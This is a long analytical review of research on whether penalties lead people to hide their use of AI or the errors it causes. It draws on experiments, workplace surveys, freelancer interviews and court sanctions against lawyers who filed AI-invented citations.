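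Butler and colleagues did not preregister the study or check whether each reviewer had noticed the AI label, which appeared in the message describing the code. Some clearly had, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the label and in 7 of 236 on code without it. But if many others overlooked the label, the true penalty could be larger than the measured one.

The result fits what Gai and colleagues found at a large Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues summarise. Reviewers there rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent on average, but nearly all the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. In the emoji experiment, too, regular AI users increased their punishment less steeply as a worker's AI use rose.

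Schilke and Reimann are less hopeful, though in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* they accept that the penalty may fade as AI spreads. They found a smaller penalty among people with favourable attitudes to technology, but it did not disappear, and Reimann says it persisted even among people who used AI often. Perhaps liking AI matters less than working in a place where everybody uses it and knows that everybody else does. That would explain both results, though none of these studies tested it directly. Microsoft engineers are much closer to that situation than police officers in King County, where prosecutors refuse any narrative written with AI.

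If the penalty discourages people from disclosing AI use, errors may also be harder to catch, because readers who don't know that AI wrote something have less reason to look for its mistakes. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 participants read news stories with no note about AI, a one-line note or a detailed one. Only the detailed note reduced their trust, but both notes made them check the story's sources more often. A short note might therefore get readers to check sources without much loss of trust, although an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a modest fall.

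### What users do when others can see

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) studied the users themselves. Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, and analysed the work of 449 (one withdrew). Each worker identified the objects in 50 blurred images. After each answer, the worker saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a human-resources specialist would assess them, and that 30% of them would get a second job at twice the pay.

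For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for those whose switching was private. They were also less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%), making about an eighth more mistakes.

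Workers whose AI use was observed spent about two seconds longer on their first answers than workers whose use was private, but got no more of them right. They were also no better at spotting bad advice, and did about as well as if they had rejected recommendations at random. When Almog simulated randomly rejecting 14% of the recommendations that the workers with private use had accepted, those workers' benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the observed workers.

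This fits the model's prediction that a penalty for use can reduce use without reducing errors per use. In this experiment, lower use increased errors overall because the AI was more accurate than any of the workers alone. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, avoiding it might have improved the work.

The workers' fear was hard to remove. Almog told half of those under observation that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork. They avoided the AI just as much as the other observed workers, and some said the reassurance had raised the expectations they had to meet. Workers in all groups also knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. They seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. When Almog asked which strength they wanted public feedback to mention, 25.8% of the workers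 who expected the feedback to reveal their reliance on AI chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose use was private.

They had some reason to worry. Almog later asked 93 rehired workers to score other workers, and paid them more if they ended up with an accurate partner. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Sixty-nine of the 93 scorers gave significantly lower scores to workers who relied more on AI, even though the scorers had been through the same kind of assessment.

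In the main experiment, workers avoided AI rather than concealing their use of it, because the software recorded every switch and they could look independent only by being independent. A smaller episode comes closer to concealment. Almog had planned to state in the public feedback whether each observed worker had relied on AI more or less than average. A university ethics committee worried that this could harm the workers, so Almog asked them whether they wanted it left out. About 30% did, and Almog then removed it for everybody. These workers were trying to keep real information from future employers. But withholding information with permission is easier than hiding AI use from someone who has a right to know, and Almog had no comparison group that faced a smaller penalty.

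People's answers about AI use also depend on how researchers ask. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), 208 participants wrote captions, and 13 said in response to an unpaid question that they had used outside help such as ChatGPT. When another question paid them for accurately predicting whether a detection tool would flag their captions, 29 said it might. Only half of the 26 people who had pasted in text in nearly every round said their captions might be flagged. The additional answers don't necessarily amount to admissions, since someone who wrote their own captions might expect the detector to make a mistake. The researchers also rewarded accuracy but did not threaten punishment.

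Experimenters have also tested warnings. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers were told that a detector would check their text for AI, but they faced no penalty if it found any. In the model's terms, this raises the detection probability and leaves the fine at zero, so any response would have to come from embarrassment or conscience. The paper also cites a 2008 study of medical students, whose plagiarism rate fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced detection software together with penalties. This suggests that the combination can deter people, but the school introduced both at once, so their effects can't be separated, and the study compared successive classes rather than random groups.

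There is some evidence that consequences for mistakes make people rely on AI less readily. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and overrode it more, roughly as supporters of penalties for error would expect. However, Almog's workers showed that people can override AI more often without checking it well. The participants in the 2026 experiment also had no mistakes in signed work to report afterwards, so it didn't test whether penalties lead people to hide mistakes.

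### Who gets the blame for a mistake

Users who sign off on AI work may be right to fear blame for the AI's errors. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system. Participants divided responsibility between the two members using a slider from 0 to 100.

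Participants gave the human between 7 and 14 points more when the partner was an AI. In the second experiment, for example, the human received about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 to 54 with a human one. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or just put the wrong numbers on some files. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions, and this belief statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

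The scenarios gave no reason to blame either partner more, so the extra points look like a bias against the human. But they only partly support the idea of a moral crumple zone. The slider divided blame between only two parties, so participants could not blame the software company or the bank's managers. In the first experiment, participants imagined themselves as the loan officer and assigned themselves 48 points and the AI slightly more than half. Elish's term also describes an operator who had little control over the system, whereas these loan officers were, as far as participants knew, equal partners with the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments.

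The fourth experiment also compared how people judged themselves and others. With an AI partner, participants assigned themselves about 56 points when they imagined making the loans, and assigned another loan officer about 64. A user who signs off on a decision may therefore underestimate how harshly others will judge the same mistake, though the gap was about as wide when both partners were human.

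How much control people have affects how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the final emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the rest, while people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. A police officer who can rewrite a draft or throw it away is more like the people who had a choice. Faas and colleagues asked only the overseers, so the experiment cannot show the effect that matters for a crumple zone, which is whether onlookers would also excuse someone who had no choice.

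Neither set of experiments penalized anyone who was blamed or gave anyone an error to report. Feeling responsible could lead a user to admit an error, or it could make the user more afraid of the consequences. Unlike a participant giving a rating on a slider, a jury or medical board has to decide whether a person took reasonable care and what should follow if they did not, and it usually hears much more about what happened.

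### What makes writers disclose

Fang and Lee addressed disclosure most directly. They list the chance of detection separately from the penalty for misclaiming, which is useful because a university can change either one alone. But they had no participants of their own, so their paper cannot show that stricter penalties increase disclosure, how large the effect would be, or whether penalties work better when detection is likely.

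The list includes no penalty for mistakes in the work, so even testing every item on it would not cover a lawyer who fears a fine for a false citation.

The follow-up, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026), asked 727 people to imagine different pieces of writing and say whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI. It did not study penalties. It varied the purpose of the text, how the writer had used AI, and whether the participant took the role of reader or writer. Readers thought disclosure necessary more often than writers did. Both groups thought it more necessary when the writer could not have produced the text without AI or had pasted its output straight in. The writer's effort had no significant effect.

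In the study by Fang and colleagues, letting the AI take the lead made readers think disclosure more necessary but made writers think it less necessary. If the same is true of police reports, officers who let the software decide what to say will feel the least need to mention it, although their readers would most want to know. However, the study measured opinions about disclosure, and people do not always do what they think necessary.

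### The missing test

None of these experiments randomly assigns a penalty for an AI error and then measures whether users report the error or disclose their AI use. That is the most important evidence missing from the argument that punishment leads users to hide AI use and incidents, and evidence that people dislike AI users cannot replace it.

The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant mistakes in AI drafts and ask participants to edit and sign the drafts. Participants would later receive a fact sheet exposing any mistakes they had missed. They could then report those mistakes or stay silent, knowing that the researchers would audit one draft in five. Because the researchers would know how many mistakes each draft contained, they would have the separate count of errors that a fair test needs.

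Suppose one group of participants would lose $1 for a mistake and a second group would lose $4, whether they reported it or an audit found it. Hiding a known mistake would save 80 cents on average at the lower fine and $3.20 at the higher one. The model predicts that the second group would sign fewer false drafts but report a smaller share of the mistakes they later discovered. A third group could lose $4 if an audit found a mistake, but only 80 cents, or slightly less, if they reported it. If the model is right, this group would be nearly as careful as the second and would report a much larger share of the mistakes they discovered.

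Giving other participants drafts by a human writer would show whether AI changes any of this. Participants might confess more readily if they could blame the software, or less readily if confessing also revealed that they had used it. The stakes would be a few dollars in an anonymous study rather than a perjury charge or a lost career, so the experiment would show the direction of each effect better than its size.

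## Surveys and interviews on hidden AI use

Researchers have mostly used surveys and interviews to learn how often people hide AI use in their ordinary jobs, and why. Experiments show how people behave in situations that researchers have set up.

### How many people hide it

In the largest of these surveys, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57% of employees said they had used AI in "non-transparent ways". The survey began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

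The question began "At your work, how often have you…", and two of its endings concerned openness: "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "presented AI-generated content as your own". The first covers a police officer who asks a chatbot to check a date and doesn't mention it. The second arguably covers an officer who signs an AI-written narrative, even if the whole department knows about the software.

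The chart in the report appears to show that 61% had avoided revealing their AI use and 55% had presented AI content as their own. If so, the 57% figure is probably something like an average. It can't be the share who had done at least one of the two, which would be at least 61%. Nor can it be the share who had done both, which would be at most 55%, although a reader might get that impression from Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*.

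All these figures include people who answered "rarely". Only 42% had avoided revealing their AI use at least sometimes. The questions also seem to have gone only to employees who use AI. Since 27% of employees never use it, the share of all employees who had ever avoided revealing their use would be closer to 45%.

Other surveys have found very different rates. Infosys' *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed 2,603 office workers at large companies in nine countries. Only 9% said they downplayed their AI use, while 11% said they overstated it and 79% said they reported it accurately. But Infosys, which sells AI services, offered only those three answers and the option of declining to answer. Someone who never mentions AI doesn't fit any of the three, and might well choose "accurately".

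In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, nearly 80% of 1,006 American office workers said they were open about AI use with managers and peers. This figure doesn't cover openness with people outside the organisation who receive the work. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) said they would tell colleagues about AI but not clients. Similarly, a sergeant may know that an officer used Draft One to write a police report when the defence lawyer does not.

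Together, the surveys suggest that not mentioning AI use is common and that actively misleading people about it is much less common. They support little more than that, because hardly any two of them measured the same thing.

### Whether hiding is declining

WalkMe, a software company, has asked American workers about AI every year since 2024. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, according to *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share who had pretended in a meeting to know about AI also fell, from 45.2% to 28.3%.

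The 2026 survey covered 2,037 people. If the 2025 sample was similar in size, the 16-point drop is far too large to be due to chance. WalkMe attributes the drop to workers "becoming more comfortable" with AI, which would fit the experiments in which the social penalty for using AI shrank where everybody used it.

WalkMe's figures don't show whether workers have become more open about AI or have changed what they count as dishonest. Whether someone is "passing off" AI work depends on whether they think a reader would expect to be told. One freelancer in a study described below compared AI with Microsoft Office, which nobody declares using. If more workers now think that way, fewer will admit to passing off AI work, even if they tell their readers no more than before. The figures do make it unlikely that workers feel guiltier about AI than they did in 2025.

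### The reasons people give

Two older surveys asked directly about reasons for hiding AI use. Slack found that 48% of desk workers would be uncomfortable telling their manager they had used AI for common tasks, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of workers think using AI makes them look lazy*. Slingshot, another software company, found that 45% of employees kept quiet about their AI use, according to BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*. The table also includes the one reason Infosys reported.

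| Reason | Who gave it | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI feels like cheating | Workers uncomfortable telling a manager | 47% | ITPro |
| Might seem less competent | Workers uncomfortable telling a manager | 46% | ITPro |
| Might seem lazy | Workers uncomfortable telling a manager | 46% | ITPro |
| Others might judge them | Workers aged 18–28 | 47% | BetaNews |
| Might seem to be cutting corners | Workers aged 18–28 | 44% | BetaNews |
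| No need to tell anyone | Workers aged 29–44 | 44% | BetaNews |
| No need to tell anyone | Workers aged 45–60 | 57% | BetaNews |
| No need to tell anyone | Workers aged 61 and over | 47% | BetaNews |
| Might seem less skilled or capable | Workers who downplay their AI use | Over half | Infosys |

Most of these are worries about reputation, and they match the social penalty the experiments measured. Company rules mattered much less. In Slack's survey, a policy against AI was the least common reason for discomfort.

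The contrast between generations is weaker than it looks. Slingshot surveyed only 500 people, so each age group probably included fewer than 60 who kept their AI use quiet. A percentage based on so few people could easily be off by 13 points. BetaNews also reports different reasons for different age groups, and doesn't say how many of the youngest workers saw no need to disclose their AI use.

Fear of job loss appears in statistical work on the Infosys data, discussed below, but Infosys did not report it as a reason for downplaying AI. Competition can also keep workers from disclosing their AI use. Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne study, told HR Grapevine (2025) that workers feel pressure to use AI just to keep up, and that "if employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing".

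Her survey supports the second remark only indirectly. Among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, 67% had broken rules, for instance by putting company data into public tools. The figure was 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. But these figures measure rule-breaking rather than hiding, and employees with no AI policy have fewer rules to break. Also, only 6% of employees reported a ban, while about three times as many did not know whether they had a policy.

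### What freelancers tell their clients

Surveys with fixed answers can make silence about AI use look more deliberate than it is. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) began with long interviews of 41 freelancers. Sixteen (39%) told clients about their AI use only if asked, three (7%) would not tell them at all, and eight decided case by case. Nine mentioned it but added reassurances, such as saying AI had only helped with proofreading, and five (12%) fully disclosed it without being asked.

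Most of those who kept quiet did so because raising the subject felt unnecessary or awkward, like discussing which program they used for email, rather than because they feared the client's reaction. In a follow-up survey of 100 freelancers, nearly two-thirds also believed that clients could usually spot AI work. One said that if a client did not bring it up, "I assume that's a silent 'yes'". Clients were less confident, rating their own ability to recognise AI work at 3.1 out of 5, and the platforms gave them no tools for detecting it.

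This doesn't fit well with the economic model, in which a high chance of detection makes people more willing to disclose. These freelancers thought detection was likely and disclosed less because of it, since they took the client's silence as permission. In the model, discovery leads to a penalty, but the freelancers mostly didn't expect one. They knew a client could cancel a contract or ask for a refund, but none described a direct conflict over AI, and one said the benefits of using it "just outweigh the cons so much".

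About 26% of clients wanted freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but under 9% of freelancers said they would. Most clients (78%) allowed AI, which means many freelancers were keeping quiet about AI use that their client would have accepted.

Hwang and colleagues showed another 100 freelancers policies that real clients had written and asked how they would respond. The more a policy encouraged AI use, the more willing the freelancers were to disclose it. When a policy banned AI, clients expected anyone who broke the rule to say so, but freelancers often thought it better to stay silent because disclosure would only confirm the misconduct.

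This is what the model predicts for a penalty on AI use, and it is some of the clearest evidence in this literature that such a penalty suppresses disclosure, although the behaviour was imagined. The freelancers also said they would follow an explicit rule, so a ban might reduce AI use while also keeping those who used AI anyway from disclosing it.

### What researchers disclose when a conference asks

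Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had AI disclosure policies. They examined 13,867 disclosure statements from two of these conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026. Statements appeared in 40% of the papers accepted by EMNLP and 64% of those submitted to ICLR.

We can't tell from the remaining papers how many researchers hid AI use, because some had nothing to disclose. The disclosure statements are more informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 researchers, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated data, proposed hypotheses or helped to develop theories, and much less necessary when it had tidied the prose. In practice, authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code.

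Authors may be disclosing harmless uses of AI and leaving out embarrassing ones, or they may use AI mostly for polishing and code. Mohapatra and Pruthi's data fit either explanation, because they cover what authors disclosed and not what they did. A survey of 777 researchers that they cite suggests a more ordinary reason for not disclosing AI use, which is that people judge their own use appropriate or too normal to need mentioning.

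The 109 researchers also expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work in the statement, but 98% of statements at EMNLP and 77% at ICLR did not do so. The Maricopa County template for police reports includes a sentence accepting responsibility, which suggests that authors would supply one if their form contained it. Authors are responsible for their papers with or without the sentence, so omitting it does not let them escape blame.

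### How many people fear blame for errors

None of the reasons in the table is fear of punishment for an AI's mistakes. This is only weak evidence that nobody has that fear, because respondents usually pick from a list and companies tend to publish the popular answers. But it means the high rates of hidden AI use don't prove that penalties for errors cause concealment.

The nearest figure comes from Infosys, which found that 19% of junior staff and middle managers worried about being held responsible if AI went wrong at work, compared with 10% of senior leaders. Weighted by group size, that is about 18% of all respondents. Infosys reports this worry among other things that might discourage people from using AI, so respondents were apparently explaining why they might avoid AI, not why they might hide their use of it.

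Infosys found that middle managers were the most likely to downplay their AI use, even though junior staff were just as worried about responsibility. Something besides fear of blame therefore also seems to matter, perhaps the poorer training and guidance that middle managers reported.

One analysis, *The Reputational Tax of AI*, does connect errors to concealment. An AI research system called Denario analysed survey answers from 2,395 people who used AI at least weekly, and excluded 208 who used it less. The data are almost certainly the same as Infosys's, because the two groups add up to the Infosys sample size of 2,603 and the categories of downplaying, overstating and accurate reporting also match.

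Denario estimated that each step up a scale of how often people thought AI made mistakes raised the odds of downplaying AI use, relative to reporting it accurately, by about 17%. At Infosys's overall rates, one step would raise the share of people who downplay their use from about 9% to 10%. The link with *overstating* AI use was stronger, and one step would raise that share from 11% to about 15%. Fear of blame does not readily explain why people would exaggerate their use of a tool they think is unreliable.

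Denario attributes the downplaying to fear of blame, but no question in its model measured that fear. Job insecurity was a much better predictor. Workers who were somewhat unconfident about keeping their jobs had 2.7 times the comparison group's odds of downplaying AI.

Two further results bear more directly on blame, but they conflict. People who felt safe experimenting and making mistakes at work were no less likely to downplay their AI use, though they should have been if fear of punishment for errors leads people to hide it. But people whose workplace encouraged candid discussion were less likely to downplay it, and Infosys's question about candour mentioned speaking "without fear of repercussions". All of these results are correlations from a single survey, so an anxious person might report more AI errors, less candour and more hiding without any of them causing the others.

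The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026) surveyed 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, and 28% said they blamed their own mistakes on AI. Doing so means admitting that they used it, so a penalty for errors might make some people more open about using AI, though their explanation of the error may be false.

The surveys come closest to showing whether workers hide AI errors because they fear the consequences, but they don't establish it. In the Melbourne study, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Gillespie and her colleagues did not ask them whether they told anyone, or whether the likely consequences affected that choice. The results therefore can't distinguish workers who corrected an error openly from those who hoped nobody would notice.

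### Staying silent about harmful output

In June 2026 HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reported that 30% of employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour inside their company, because they feared retaliation. The figure's origin is worth tracing because it seems to be the missing evidence.

It comes from a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the sample as 1,200 non-technical employees who used AI at work and 1,200 top executives. A research firm ran the survey between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, so the answers were about five months old when HRreview covered them. HRreview places the respondents "across the UK", but Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows,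 survey finds* places them across Europe and North America.

The question was about what AI systems do, not about errors in work the respondent had signed. Retaliation could also mean something other than punishment for a mistake. HRreview explains that workers might fear looking resistant to innovation, and Writer's other results make that fear reasonable. Sixty per cent of the executives planned to lay off people who couldn't or wouldn't adopt AI, and 77% said employees who refused to become proficient would not be considered for promotion.

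Wei and colleagues found a small example of this in a lecturer who preferred not to mention a failed AI experiment to colleagues who "won't hear anything bad against it". The lecturer faced no penalty for using AI or for the failure, but wanted to avoid the reaction to criticising the tool. An employer that removed every penalty for AI use and error could still lose reports of AI failures in this way, and might make the problem worse if it removed the penalties by celebrating AI.

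In the survey, 28% of employees had seen AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. If they were as likely as other employees to feel unsafe reporting problems, about 8% of all employees had both seen such output and felt unsafe reporting it. Some of them may have reported it anyway, but HRreview does not say how many. In the same survey, 90% of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns, so executives are poorly placed to notice the problem.

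### What people leave out of their answers

People who hide AI use from their manager may also hide it from a researcher. The Melbourne survey was anonymous for this reason, but according to its report, employees may still have understated their behaviour to look good.

In the caption-writing experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, 13 of the 208 participants (6%) admitted AI help when simply asked, while 29 (14%) expected a detector to flag their captions when offered money for a correct prediction. The difference gives some idea of how much the results depend on the question asked.

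Three of the 13 people who first said they had used AI later changed their answer to no, so 19 of the 29 who said yes when offered money had said no at first. One participant had used ChatGPT only to ask why a woman in a picture was carrying a white umbrella, which no detector could find. Thirteen of the 29 had never pasted any text, though some may have retyped AI output.

Doubling the figures from workplace surveys would therefore be wrong. The 26 participants who pasted text into nearly every caption are better evidence of undercounting. Thirteen of them predicted that the detector would find nothing, even though an honest answer would not have hurt them. Some of the 13 may have written their captions in another program first, but probably not all of them.

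The same doubt applies to the reasons people give. "I didn't feel the need to tell anyone" is a more comfortable answer than "I was afraid of what would happen", so surveys may understate how common fear is.

Surveys are likely to undercount hidden AI use most where penalties are harshest. Suppose that 20% of workers at a lenient firm hide their AI use, and 90% of those admit it in a survey. At a strict firm, 40% hide it, but only 50% of those admit it. The survey would find 18% at the lenient firm and 20% at the strict one, and a researcher would conclude that strictness made almost no difference when it had doubled the hiding.

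## Case records: sanctioned lawyers and blamed employees

When a lawyer files a brief with citations that an AI invented, a judge often describes the mistake, the lawyer's explanation and the penalty in a public order. Hundreds of these orders now exist, so lawyers are the best-documented group of users penalized for AI errors in work they signed. Unlike surveys, the orders don't depend on what people admit to a researcher, but they cover only errors that somebody caught.

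### What a lawyer's signature promises

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, explained that anyone who signs a brief attests to having reviewed it and takes responsibility for its accuracy, whoever or whatever wrote it. The signer must therefore read every case the brief cites. Lawyers break the rules by signing and filing false citations, not by using AI to draft, so the penalty is for the error.

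The lawyer who signs a brief may not be the one who used AI. The firm in *LNU* had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs and, according to its lawyers, forbade them to use AI. Mike Singh Sethi signed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, and said he hadn't known that a subordinate had used AI. The judges did not accept this as an excuse, because he would have discovered the problem if he had tried to read the cases. He doesn't fit the idea of a moral crumple zone very well, since anyone who looks up an invented case can find out that it doesn't exist. An officer checking a police report, by contrast, has to rely on memory and video.

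Some courts have decided against requiring lawyers to disclose AI use. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the proposal after many commenters called it unnecessary, as Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026).

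Most penalties are modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 entries for American lawyers in the main public list of these decisions. Only 158 (27%) recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 (20%) recorded a professional sanction. The sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. A federal judge in Maine only required a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write clear procedures for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). But in a Mississippi case where both sides had cited invented authorities, the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

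### A growing list of cases

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, maintains the list. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually a fake citation, and if the court discussed the AI use more than in passing. About 90% of the decisions on the list at the end of 2025 were written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

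| Date | Decisions listed worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | Charlotin |
| April 2026 | 1,352 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Entries for American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Elrod took the growth of the list as a sign that warnings had failed. She wrote that after years of news stories, training sessions and pleas from judges, the problem "is getting worse—not better".

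She may be right, but the number of decisions could rise even if lawyers were becoming more careful. Suppose lawyers use AI in 1,000 briefs one year, 4% of those briefs contain a fake citation, and courts expose a quarter of the fakes. That produces ten decisions. If lawyers use AI in 3,000 briefs the next year, 2% contain a fake, and courts expose half of them, there will be 30 decisions, three times as many, even though the error rate has halved.

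Detection of fake citations has almost certainly improved. Opponents now have a financial reason to look for them, since courts may make the offending lawyer pay for their time. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found fake citations in their filing. A New York judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found his fake citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake citations, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) quotes.

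Charlotin has become better at finding cases too. Other people send him decisions, and he has built a program that checks references. In one Kansas case, the court had not established whether a filing contained invented references, and the program found at least two.

The list also seems to have stopped accelerating. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six a day by December. Between 29 December and the following 10 October he added 1,472, or about five a day. The sanctions may not be the reason, since Charlotin may not have time to add cases any faster. He told Bloomberg Government in December that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

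Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves in court could provide a better test of deterrence, because people who represent themselves have no licence to lose and judges often let them off with a warning. If sanctions made lawyers more careful, lawyers' share of cases should fall over time, as long as AI use and detection changed similarly for both groups. Lawyers account for 39% of all American entries, but Vaquill gives yearly figures only for lawyers, so we can't tell whether their share has fallen.

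The list also contains less information about AI than its size suggests. In 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers, the AI tool is recorded only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so people usually can't tell which product failed, even after a court has exposed the error and written an opinion about it.

### Lawyers who admit the error and lawyers who don't

In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved cases involving American lawyers from Charlotin's list, examining how the lawyers responded once they knew, or should have known, about the errors. Those who promptly admitted the problem faced serious consequences much less often, while those who gave misleading explanations, blamed others or introduced new errors faced them considerably more often. However, candour offered only limited protection, since nearly every highly material error led to a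 serious consequence.

Factors other than candour may explain part of this pattern. A lawyer with one fake citation on a minor point will find it easier to confess than one who has invented half a brief. Judges also describe the lawyer's attitude in the order that announces the penalty, and a judge who has decided to be severe may well describe it less kindly. Some opinions provide more direct evidence, because the judges say in them that honesty would have changed the result.

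In *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh was the only lawyer to sign a reply brief in which the judges found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. One of the cases she cited had decided the opposite of what she claimed. When the judges asked her to explain, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. They didn't believe her and sent more questions. She then named several legal websites and admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

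The judges searched the case summaries on the websites she had named and couldn't find the quotations. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that she had checked none of it. They fined her $2,500 and said they would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In June 2025, a Texas magistrate judge had criticised Hersh for recklessness in another case but had not fined her. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later, so criticism without a fine did not deter her.

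*LNU* involved outright denial. Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two nonexistent cases while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi then asked the court to replace them with two real cases that had similar names, calling the mistakes "typographical errors". Neither replacement supported the point it was cited for. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then admitted a few minutes later that somebody might have. The two lawyers conceded that AI was the probable source only after the court threatened sanctions.

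The lawyers insisted that they had honestly believed the errors were typing mistakes. The judges concluded that they had known this was false and had picked the replacement cases to cover up what had happened. The court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For two years, it also required every lawyer at the firm to state under penalty of perjury whether AI had helped with each filing. The judges said the discipline was severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour. They wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief.

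The Ninth Circuit judges also wrote that there is "no upside" to passing off an AI error as a typing error, since the rules on accuracy are the same whatever the source. But they wrote in the same opinion that minor typing errors don't necessarily break the rules, whereas failing to read the cases does. A lawyer who can persuade a court that a fake citation was a typing error might therefore escape punishment, which is a reason to hide the AI's role even where courts don't object to AI.

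The sanctions in other cases are harder to compare. A lawyer who admitted using AI to draft a brief still got a $1,000 fine and a referral to the disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Hersh paid more nine days later, but in a different court and for different errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules but sanctioned only two. The third had taken responsibility for the errors, but he had also received the brief at the last minute.

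The most severe penalties often punish other misconduct as well. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had responded to a request for four nonexistent cases by sending the court 1,395 pages of other cases. She admitted the truth only when a judge questioned her. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and owed a $625,000 malpractice judgment. We therefore can't tell how much of her punishment was for hiding the AI error.

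### Admitting an error before anyone asks

The judges in *Fletcher* describe leniency for lawyers who tell the truth after the court has noticed a problem. In the economic model, the reduced penalty for self-reporting is for people who come forward before then. A court could therefore greatly reduce penalties for honest answers and still give lawyers no reason to report a problem before the court notices it.

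Suppose a lawyer discovers a fake citation in a brief filed last month, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will notice it. The court fines lawyers $1,000 if they admit the error and $2,500 if they lie about it. Reporting the error now costs $1,000. Waiting, and admitting it only if the court asks, costs $200 on average. The higher fine for lying gives the lawyer a reason to tell the truth when asked, but not to report the error before then. To encourage reporting, the court would have to fine lawyers who come forward unprompted no more than $200, or punish those who knew about an error and waited.

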